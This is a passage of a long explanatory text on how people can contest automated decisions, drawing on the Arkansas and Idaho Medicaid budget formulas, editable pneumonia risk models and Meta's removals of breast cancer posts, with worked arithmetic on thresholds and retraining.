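In the last row, the formula estimates that this person needs more than last year, but the rule cuts her budget by a quarter. If her budget last year had been $32,640, the increase would have been exactly 25 per cent and she would get $40,800. If last year's budget had been one dollar less, she would get $24,000. Anyone can find this flaw with simple arithmetic, because the department wrote the rule down.

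In July 2011 Idaho changed the tool's weights, variables and constant, and many budgets fell, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The state's notices gave the new figure without explaining it. One plaintiff, K.S., lost $8,668.41. Chief Judge Lynn Winmill compared her calculation sheets for the two years himself and could not work out why.

The health department told Winmill that explaining reductions would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a database upgrade costing millions. A former assessor estimated that listing the changed answers and the reasons for them would take half an hour or less. Winmill required officials to give people those answers and reasons. He also required them to disclose changes to the system itself, because an assessor could not know, for example, that Medicaid had begun to pay less for hearing loss.

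### What the lawyers found

In Arkansas, Legal Aid first went to federal court, where it won better notices for recipients in November 2016. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department's software and the founder of the RUGs system gave different results for the same client. The Markup (2020) reports that the litigation revealed that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The department also admitted that it had lost the data behind the number of hours for each group.

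In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyer told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the court ordered the state to disclose its "secret formula" within weeks of the lawsuit. Experts for the plaintiffs then examined the formula and the data behind it. Their findings take up much of Judge Winmill's 2016 ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, in the US District Court for the District of Idaho.

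To build the tool, the health department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had missing or unbelievable entries, including a $24 million budget for one person. The department finally loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. One region was substantially underrepresented. The department replied that its final sample was still statistically significant. Winmill thought this did not resolve the problem, because so many known errors suggested that there were unknown ones too.

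The department's officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10 or 15 per cent of participants, or hundreds of people. They knew it needed recalculating every year but had not done this or checked how many budgets were too low. The lawsuit exposed these faults but also delayed their repair because, according to one manager, lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the tool while the case was running.

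Staff had caught many of these errors before the state abolished human review. They raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People had presumably requested most of these reviews because their budgets seemed wrong, so the figure does not measure the tool's overall error rate, but it does suggest that many complaints were sound.

The appeal that remained was much weaker. A manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no regulation defined. A hearing officer could send a case back for another look but could not change the budget. Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Yet a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

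Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process. This went further than the Houston ruling, which let teachers challenge how the district had calculated their scores but not whether the model was sensible. He ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, he let the two sides decide what to change and said he would impose a remedy only if they failed to agree.

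### What a repair could fix

A mistake like the vendor's is easy to repair once someone has found it, as a simplified version of the Arkansas rules shows. Suppose the rules give 40 hours to people who need heavy help and have cerebral palsy, and 28 hours to other people who need heavy help. The software never reads the box for cerebral palsy, so everyone who needs heavy help gets 28. A programmer can find the faulty branch, correct it, and run every stored assessment through the old and new versions. Hours change only for people with cerebral palsy who need heavy help, and they all go up to 40. Anyone can also check the software against the printed rules by working through a few cases by hand and comparing the answers.

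Idaho's formula was equally readable but harder to repair. An official could change the amount for one answer without changing the others, as some trained models also allow. But the amounts came from a statistical fit to 733 records. To correct one by hand, the official would need to know the right figure, and refitting the formula to better records could change them all.

Correcting the software did not settle whether the Arkansas groups were fair. About 4,000 people lost hours, but the vendor's mistake affected only hundreds, so most probably lost hours because the rules worked as the department intended.

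One argument for such rules is that two people with the same answers get the same hours, whichever nurse visits them. The federal Medicaid agency had also approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. But equal treatment helps people only if the hours are enough for those in the group, and the department had lost the data that might have shown whether they were.

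Legal Aid suspected that the system did the most harm to people with the most severe disabilities. Most of the hundred or so people who came to it for help had received at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of those hours. But people who seek out a lawyer have probably lost more than average, and the department released no figures on who gained and who lost.

### Public notice as a way to reach the formula

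In January 2017 seven ARChoices recipients sued in state court over how the department had adopted the formula. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, explains in his slides *Contestability* that American agencies cannot simply announce new regulations. A common procedure is to publish a proposal, take public comments for at least 30 days, perhaps hold hearings, and then adopt a final rule. Arkansas has its own version of these requirements. The department had published a notice in late 2015 about merging its old programmes into ARChoices, but the recipients argued that the notice had not mentioned the new method for setting hours.

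The department replied that the seven plaintiffs should have gone through their individual appeals first. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld a temporary order that protected them. On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly.

An appeal by one recipient has a much narrower effect. According to Legal Aid's handout, she had 30 days to file. If she filed within 10, her hours continued until the hearing, but she had to repay the department for the extra care if she lost. At the hearing, she could use doctors' statements and other witnesses to correct mistakes in the assessment and show what she would go without if her hours were cut. If she won, she kept her old hours, but the next person with the same assessment answers still got the lower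 number of hours.

The notice claim stopped the formula for everybody without any recipient having to prove that it had given her too few hours. But it left the state free to bring the formula back after giving proper notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department instead proposed an emergency rule, which needed no public notice, and that a legislative council approved it within the week. Griffen suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two.

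The department could not go back to having nurses set hours either. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas by email that it had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Griffen's order therefore left the state without a federally approved way to set hours.

Later in 2018 a legislative subcommittee approved rules to bring back the same formula, this time after proper notice. Recipients testified that the formula had left them with too little care, and a chairman said that legislators had taken note. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, says that the legislature then told the state to get rid of the system. The right to comment gave recipients a public hearing but no power to block the formula, which legislators ended.

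### How the two states have assessed people since

Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019 with a simpler system that still used algorithms. According to the lawyer's account, the old system had cut people's hours, while the new one found 30 per cent of recipients ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. Legal Aid sued again, this time against individual officials, and the state settled for almost $500,000. It also agreed to fix the appeals process, explain cuts better and keep statistics. In late 2025 the Arkansas Department of Human Services invited comments for 30 days on proposed changes to its assessment manual, to take effect in April 2026 (*Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, 2025).

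Idaho took longer and still had no replacement in 2025. In 2016 the court approved a settlement that required a new system, and it declared that participants and the public had a right to inspect and copy the state's budget-setting methods. The state agreed to finish by 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022. The health department invited public comments on a new model in late 2021. The following spring, the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns about it, according to a document in the minutes of the Idaho Legislature (2026).

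The state also wanted to use an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic". In 2024 the two sides chose a special master, an expert who reports to the judge and helps carry out a settlement. The state was still choosing an assessment tool in September 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

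An early injunction has given the plaintiffs some protection during the delay. It restored their budgets to pre-July 2011 levels and barred reductions until the state could explain them properly, and the court later extended it to everyone in the programme. The delay has also caused political problems. News From The States reported that a 2026 bill proposed cutting payments to care providers by $21.8 million. Some legislators argued that they had raised those payments in 2022 partly to support a budget tool that never came into use.

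### What the 2024 workshop recommended

In January 2024 officials, technology companies, academics and lawyers met to discuss how people could contest decisions made with government AI. One participant was a severely disabled woman who described the difficulty of challenging Idaho's automated assessments. Landau and colleagues' *Challenging the Machine* (2024) sets out 17 recommendations that followed from the meeting. Several of them address faults that the courts had found in the two states:

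- **Notice before adoption.** Agencies should tell the public before they decide to automate, and give enough detail for people to challenge the whole system before it harms large numbers of them.
- **Tests on real cases.** Agencies should try out a system, and any significant change to it, before using it in the field. Nobody in the trial should end up worse off than under the old method. A trial that included people with cerebral palsy might have caught the Arkansas mistake.
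- **Records.** An agency should be able to reproduce any decision that someone disputes, and should document the data and assumptions behind the system. Arkansas could not produce the data behind its hours.
- **No secrecy claims by contractors.** A vendor should not be able to use trade secrets or copyright to block a challenge, as the publishers of both Idaho assessments tried to do.
- **The legal standard comes first.** If the law promises care that is medically necessary, a person should be able to present evidence of need that the software does not consider.

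They also want agencies to track how many people challenge a system's decisions, and to redesign or retire the system if the number is high. A low number would not prove a system works well, though, because many participants in Idaho could not file an appeal without help.

Landau and colleagues also recommend that every system have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automation if people cannot contest it effectively. Arkansas needed one in 2018, but the federal agency had ruled out going back to the nurses' judgement that the formula had replaced. They also want federal officials, who approve state programmes, to use that power to make sure that people can contest decisions. In Arkansas, federal officials had used it to insist on the formula.

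## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could edit

A programmer could correct Arkansas's care formula by fixing one branch of its written rules. Nobody writes a trained model's parameters, so its mistakes are usually harder to find and remove. But some types of trained model let an expert find a single learned pattern and change it without retraining the rest. In the best-known example, several models learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

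### Why researchers rejected the most accurate model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one method that produced readable rules, including a rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

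The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many parameters interact in ways that are hard for people to interpret. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one data set the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight.

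The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending pregnant patients home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk, but people could see the negative weight and change it.

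### How an additive model adds up a risk

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets. It covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom died, and describes each patient by 46 features, from age to chest X-ray findings. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred type was a generalised additive model, which has the form

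$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which separate influences can be added. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and each $f$ is a curve that the training procedure learns for one feature. The curve for age, for example, contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at 85. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, $f$ has only two values. The most accurate version also has ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a doctor can view as coloured grids.

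Caruana and colleagues compared these models with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a much larger task, using 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
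| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model learned the asthma pattern as well. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may likewise have received earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either of these patterns, so it was right to worry about undiscovered errors.

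### Changing one curve

Suppose a patient with asthma has total log-odds of −2.2, of which the asthma value contributes −0.5. Her estimated risk is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.2}} \approx 0.10$$

A doctor who knows why asthma looks protective sets that value to zero. Her log-odds rise to −1.7, and her risk becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.7}} \approx 0.15$$

Changing the asthma numbers doesn't affect the predicted risk of a patient without asthma, because his sum doesn't include them. The hospital can list in advance everyone whose score will change, and by how much. As long as nobody refits the model, the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything") doesn't apply to this kind of edit. Decisions about other patients can still change if beds are short, because a patient who moves up the list may take a bed that would have gone to someone else.

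A doctor editing the model should change only the value for asthma, because deleting the whole term would also change the predictions for patients without asthma. Training centres each curve so that it averages zero across all patients. If one patient in ten has asthma and a value of −0.5, the other nine have a value of about +0.06. Deleting the term would therefore lower the predicted risk of a typical patient without asthma from 10 per cent to about 9.5. The doctor must also check any pair that includes asthma. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana points out that the same effect can appear in a feature's own curve or in a pair.

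Setting the model's asthma term to zero would also be wrong. Caruana and colleagues say that people with asthma face a much higher risk if they are not in hospital, but the records cannot show how much higher, because hospitals treated them so intensively. Withholding care to find out would be unethical, so the doctor has to choose a number by judgement, much as an Idaho official would have had to when correcting a single amount in the state's budget formula.

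### When other features carry the same pattern

Wheezing is also among the 46 features, and people with asthma often wheeze. The value for wheezing may therefore reflect some of the benefit of their intensive care, and editing the asthma value will not correct that. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model can make this worse.

In an invented example, the original model adds −0.5 to the log-odds for asthma and −0.1 for wheezing. After the developer drops asthma and refits the model, wheezing picks up part of the missing effect and its value becomes −0.35. Three patients all start at log-odds of −2.2, and nothing else in the model changes.

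| Patient | Original risk | Asthma value set to zero | Asthma dropped and model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Wheezing, no asthma | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Refitting corrects only half of the first patient's error and creates a new one for the second, who never had asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn more generally that removing a feature and retraining will change the curves for correlated features. Caruana advises keeping the problematic feature during training and removing its effect afterwards. If developers drop it first, they cannot see the problem, and it becomes harder to correct.

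Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a similar effect in image models. They trained neural networks to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Removing the influence of hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings, another irrelevant clue. Their mathematical analysis covers models with more features than training examples, so it does not carry over directly to a model with 46 features trained on thousands of patients. Even so, a court that orders an operator to "stop using" a feature might get a refitted model that relies on the same pattern through a proxy.

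### What doctors changed with GAM Changer

Experts used to need programming skills to change these curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a free tool that draws each curve in a web browser and lets the user drag, flatten or smooth part of it. Two doctors on the team used it to work on real models.

One doctor edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 young patients at a large hospital. Its predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip, worried that the model might underestimate the risk for children in that range. Predicted risk also fell at very low blood pressures. Only 19 of the 5,000 children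 in the sample had such readings, and many of the readings were probably errors. The doctor raised the predicted risk at those pressures because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. The team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital.

The other doctor advised on edits to the 2015 pneumonia model. Before setting the asthma effect to zero, the group corrected the curve for age, which rated patients over 100 about as safe as people 30 years younger. It raised their risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two patients in the sample of 5,000 who had survived.

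The group knew these figures because GAM Changer calculates them during editing. Its safeguards include:

- accuracy after each edit, for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a chosen group such as women;
- a list of the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else;
- a history that records the time of each edit and the user's reason, and lets users undo it;
- a requirement to review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

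Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this prevents careless or dishonest edits. They asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment, and the group disagreed about what needed fixing. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants found this plausible, since such people may have little experience of credit. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Another would not change the scores without asking finance experts. Raising them is a decision about how a lender should treat people, and the tool does not determine who should make it.

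No patient or loan applicant took part in any of these edits. A person with asthma whom the hospital sent home would have had little chance of discovering why, so probably only an expert looking for this error could find it. Once an expert has changed the model, the edit history could help other people challenge the result. One participant thought it would be useful to auditors, and it would also give a court the kind of record that Arkansas could not produce.

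### Whether edits make predictions better

An expert's edit can make a curve more sensible but the model's predictions worse. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an additive model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground had spread sideways. The model learned that very shallow groundwater makes spreading less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had spread at two of them.

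Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from a river with ones that fit engineering knowledge, and adjusted the related pairs. On test sites, accuracy fell from 80 to 75 per cent and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but caused 109 negative flips, cases the model got right before the change and wrong after. Most of the new errors were false alarms.

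They consider this an acceptable trade-off for a model whose reasons make physical sense. They suspect that the original was compensating for a factor missing from its data, such as soil type. But the test sites came from the same earthquake, so the test cannot show whether the edited model would do better in the next one.

Correcting the model's treatment of asthma makes admission decisions safer, but it should also make the model slightly less accurate on the old records, in which patients with asthma really did die less often. Caruana says in the slides that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to forecast deaths under existing care. A hospital that used the same forecast to decide admissions would take away the care that kept those deaths low, so doctors have a reason to accept lower accuracy on old data. The Christchurch edits have weaker support, because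 the missing soil data are only a suspected cause.

*Editable XAI* shows how much depends on whether the editor's knowledge fits the cases. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 43 non-expert participants from a university to work with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers trained the models on one part of the data and gave participants background rules drawn from a different part.

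| What participants could do | Accuracy on the model's own kind of data | Accuracy on data matching the background rules |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's rules only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit the rules by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with automatic suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing by hand lost 19 points where the model already fitted the data and gained 22 where the participants' information fitted better. The overall difference between groups in the last column was not statistically significant. Automatic suggestions, which adjusted thresholds and reorganised rules, recovered about half of the loss.

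Experts did better when they worked on known mistakes. *IDEA* (2026) tests a method that expresses a language model's decisions as a formula with a weight for each factor. Three experts looked at 100 wrong decisions, removed factors they considered irrelevant and added missing ones. Their edits corrected 38 of the errors, whereas giving a language model the same advice in words corrected 12. Because the sample contained only errors, the test could not measure how many correct decisions the edits would have made wrong. An operator would need that number before applying the change from a successful complaint to everyone.

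In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model. Participants were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, while seeing its curves made no significant difference. This gives operators a reason to let users correct predictions, but the corrections do not fix the model.

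### Building systems from arguments

Editing a curve requires turning an objection into a number. Some researchers would rather build systems from explicit arguments, so that accepting an objection changes the reasoning itself. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small loan system that lends to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave can see this definition and object that it is biased against parents. If the lender agrees, it adds an exception for parental leave, which also benefits later applicants. She could also dispute only her own refusal, for instance with evidence that her employer had encouraged her to take a break for training.

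In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), Dignum, Michael and colleagues describe a dispute as a formal dialogue. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant a youth loan because she is over 18. She could reply that the scheme makes an exception for unemployed people under 25. The lender could then dispute her age using the identity card on file, and the exchange would continue until one side had no stronger argument. An appeal like this may lead to a local change in the algorithm, while an audit may lead to a global one.

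Dignum and colleagues say no existing dialogue framework can handle a whole dispute of this kind. An institution would also have to decide in advance which kinds of argument count, and people might contest that list too. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposes checking each contested decision against a formal specification of the operator's legal duties. Programmers would have to translate the law into conditions a computer can test, which is difficult when the law depends on facts outside the system. The operator would also need exhaustive records, which may conflict with privacy.

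A further difficulty is that a trained neural network contains no list of arguments. A developer has to extract an approximate list, and revising it doesn't change the network. The developer could use the arguments to override the network's output, but that is post-hoc correction again. Even in a system built from arguments, the objection that asthma patients survived because of intensive care would defeat the rule that asthma lowers risk, but the hospital still wouldn't know what those patients' risk is.

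### What editable models cost in accuracy

Whether less readable models predict better than editable ones depends largely on the data, though operators may cite better prediction as a reason to oppose any requirement for editable models. The additive model had the highest AUC on the pneumonia records, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes it as equal to the best neural networks from the 1990s. *ParamBoost* (2026), which tests a newer type of additive model, reports that a much simpler version often does as well as or better than a complex one. In Christchurch, by contrast, a complex tree-based model reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.88 for the unedited additive model. Caruana also concedes that additive models do less well than deep networks on images and speech.

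Giving up some accuracy for a model that people can check can be worthwhile, but the loss matters. On one of the 1990s researchers' data sets, the logistic regression they chose had an AUC nine points lower than the neural network's. In every hundred pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, it ranked about nine more pairs in the wrong order. Some of those errors could have harmed patients, just as the asthma rule could have. The researchers accepted them because the network might have made worse errors about particular groups, and nobody could check.

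A general ban on less readable models would therefore be hard to justify for reading X-rays. For loans, benefits and care budgets, where the inputs are usually recorded facts about a person, an editable model is a reasonable default. A regulator could ask any developer who wants an exception to train both kinds of model and publish the difference in accuracy. The regulator would also have to limit the number of terms in an editable model, because the hospital-return model has more than 4,000 and no expert could examine them all carefully.

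Such a rule would make changes possible but would not require them. A lender with a readable model could still tell an applicant that it has looked at the curve she objects to and prefers to keep it.

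## Instagram's breast cancer removal and the repair of a classifier

Doctors could correct the pneumonia model because it held most of the effect of asthma in one place. But social media companies check photographs with classifiers, trained models that sort posts into categories such as "allowed" and "nudity", and what these models have learned is spread over many parameters. If a user proves that a classifier was wrong about one post, the company can easily restore the post, but what to do about the classifier is much less obvious. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer, and after the dispute the company changed its software and released some figures on the effect of the change.

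### One post from Brazil

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for "Pink October", an international breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's owner, then called Facebook and now Meta, bans most nudity but makes an exception for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post anyway, with no human involvement. The user appealed to the company unsuccessfully.

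The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta had set up to review its content decisions. The Board can order Meta to restore a post. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations within 60 days but may refuse them. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) records 398,597 appeals but only 53 decisions that year.

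After the Board chose the case, the company admitted a mistake and restored the post in early December. It then asked the Board to drop the case because nobody disagreed about the post any more. It also wanted the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether software or a person had made the decision.

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in January 2021, rejected both requests. The post had missed the entire October campaign, so restoring it did not undo the harm. The company had also promised to act on "identical content with parallel context", so a ruling could help other users. And if the company could end a case by correcting the error, it would in effect control which errors the Board examined. The same problem arises with any operator. For example, a lender that settles every complaint by reversing the loan refusal never has to discuss its model.

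The Board's recommendations went beyond the single post. It asked the company to improve its detection of images that contain text, so that the software would stop flagging posts like this one. It also wanted the company to tell users when software had made a decision, and to let them appeal to a person if software had removed a post for nudity. It asked the company to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish how many automated removals human reviewers later reversed.

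### What Meta changed

The Board believed that the classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Meta replied that the classifier had instead erred because it had few examples to learn from, as Instagram has very few breast cancer posts compared with posts that break the nudity rule. Meta also said it could not train the classifier to let through everything that contains the phrase, because some users add "breast cancer" to forbidden images to confuse the software.

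The user was right that the removal was an error, but by Meta's account the Board misidentified the cause. Nobody outside the company could check whether Meta or the Board was correct. This is a reason for a court or regulator to order a result, such as fewer wrongful removals of health posts, and let the engineers choose the repair.

Meta promised to improve its image analysis, collect more training examples and use human reviewers when the software was less sure. It had two improvements in place by July 2021, and their effect became public two years later. One helped the software recognise a breast cancer context from text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that this change sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers between 25 February and 27 March 2023 instead of letting the software remove them. The other was a new classifier for health images, which did the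 same for 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April, according to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* (2023).

The Board later added these numbers together and wrote that Meta had saved 3,500 posts from automatic removal. But the figure counts posts that reached reviewers, who may have removed some of them. Without a total for wrongly removed health posts, it also can't show whether Meta had fixed most of the problem or a small part of it.

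Meta continued to remove breast cancer posts by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video from Spain, posted on Facebook in 2014, that Meta removed nine years later for reasons that remained unclear. In October and November 2024, Meta wrongly removed at least 15 more such posts by users in countries including Guyana and Japan. Six showed drawings of symptoms. Meta restored all 15, but only after the Board contacted it.

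In *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), the Oversight Board treats its recommendation about detection as carried out, but says that Meta declined to guarantee human review of appeals and never engaged with the proposed audit. Meta says that human reviewers already handle most appeals and that it makes exceptions only when it is short of staff. Fifteen posts are too few to show whether the software was getting better or worse, which an audit would have measured.

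### Restoring the post or moving the threshold

A platform can respond to a successful appeal in three ways. Restoring the post is only a post-hoc correction, so the next user with a similar post has to appeal too.

Platforms also keep databases of forbidden images and automatically remove copies of them. The Verge Today describes a cartoon that Meta had wrongly put in such a database. The Board found that 215 people had appealed and 98 per cent of them had won, but the cartoon stayed in the database until the Board took up the case. Meta could have deleted this entry without retraining anything or affecting any other image, so the difficulty of changing one part of a trained model does not explain the delay.

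A platform can also raise the threshold, the score above which the software removes a post. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 photographs showing nipples. Of these, 900 break the rules and 100 are health posts that the rules allow. The classifier gives them these scores:

| Score | Forbidden posts | Allowed health posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 10 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 70 | 40 |
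| Below 0.80 | 30 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software removes 870 forbidden posts and 70 allowed ones. Raising the threshold to 0.90 saves 40 of the allowed posts but leaves up 70 more forbidden ones, fewer than two for each allowed post saved. Raising it again to 0.95 saves only 20 more allowed posts and leaves up another 200 forbidden ones, or ten for each allowed post saved. How many forbidden posts a platform should tolerate to save one health post depends on what the forbidden posts are. It might accept ten pictures of topless sunbathers, but not ten pictures published without the consent of the person in them.

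Human reviewers can improve on this. Suppose the software removes only posts that score 0.95 or more, and people check the 330 posts between 0.80 and 0.95. If they judge nine in ten correctly, the platform removes 843 forbidden posts and 16 allowed ones. Compared with a threshold of 0.80, this removes 54 fewer health posts but misses 27 more forbidden ones. The platform also has to pay people to review a third of all these photographs.

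Meta made a real change of this kind in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He called this "a trade-off" (quoted in Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and that Meta had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Over the same period, violent and graphic material on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributes the rise partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It had also switched off some faulty systems and added extra checks, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the higher threshold.

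Changing the threshold affects every kind of post the classifier scores, so it is a blunt way to resolve a complaint about one kind. In the example, ten health posts score above 0.95, higher than a third of the forbidden posts. Raising the threshold enough to keep them up would end most of the platform's enforcement, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish health posts from forbidden ones.

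### Why appeals make skewed training data

The third response is to retrain the classifier on posts that users have successfully appealed. These posts seem well suited to training because a person has corrected the software's mistake in each one, but they come only from users who appealed. In the survey that *Designing for Contestation* describes, 230 users had appealed against a platform's action, and more had decided not to.

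Suppose a platform wrongly removes 800 posts in English and 200 in Portuguese. Half of the English speakers appeal and win, but only one in ten of the Portuguese speakers do, perhaps because the platform translated its appeal form badly. The platform then has 400 corrected examples in English and 20 in Portuguese. Portuguese posts were 20 per cent of the errors but are less than 5 per cent of the corrections, so retraining will do less for Portuguese speakers, who already find it harder to appeal.

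Appeals against removal also reveal only wrongful removals. In the threshold example, the owners of 70 health posts had reason to complain, but nobody who posted one of the 30 forbidden images that stayed up would report the mistake. A classifier retrained only on overturned removals will learn to remove less. If many of the restored posts contain the words "breast cancer", it may also treat the phrase as a sign that a post is allowed, which would help users who add it to forbidden images.

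Platforms can correct much of this by adding a random sample of all their decisions to the training data and giving more weight to groups that rarely appeal. Meta already has people re-examine a sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone has complained, but it does this to estimate how often its removals are correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts that share at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram for the first half of 2026. These are averages over all of Meta's rules, so the software could get most breast cancer posts wrong without visibly changing them.

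### How a better model can harm people who never complained

Even with good data, retraining can change results for people outside the dispute. Suppose a platform tests its old and new classifiers on the same 10,000 posts, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
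| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

The new model corrects 300 errors but also produces 200 negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The people affected had no reason to dispute the old decisions, and now they have to notice the change and appeal. Some may be users whose lawful posts the new model removes, and others may be targets of abusive posts that it no longer removes.

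The accuracy figures alone do not reveal this. Accuracy would also rise by one point if the new model corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or if it corrected 1,000 and made 900. The gain depends only on the difference:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{newly right} - \text{newly wrong}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{300-200}{10{,}000} = 1\%$$

An operator can count the flips only by comparing the old and new models case by case, as Hsiao and colleagues did for their earthquake model. Platforms rarely publish such counts. Meta says that in the first half of 2026 it reduced nudity on Facebook by using large language models to catch what its older systems had missed. Meta's averages do not show how many posts the older systems judged correctly and the new ones get wrong.

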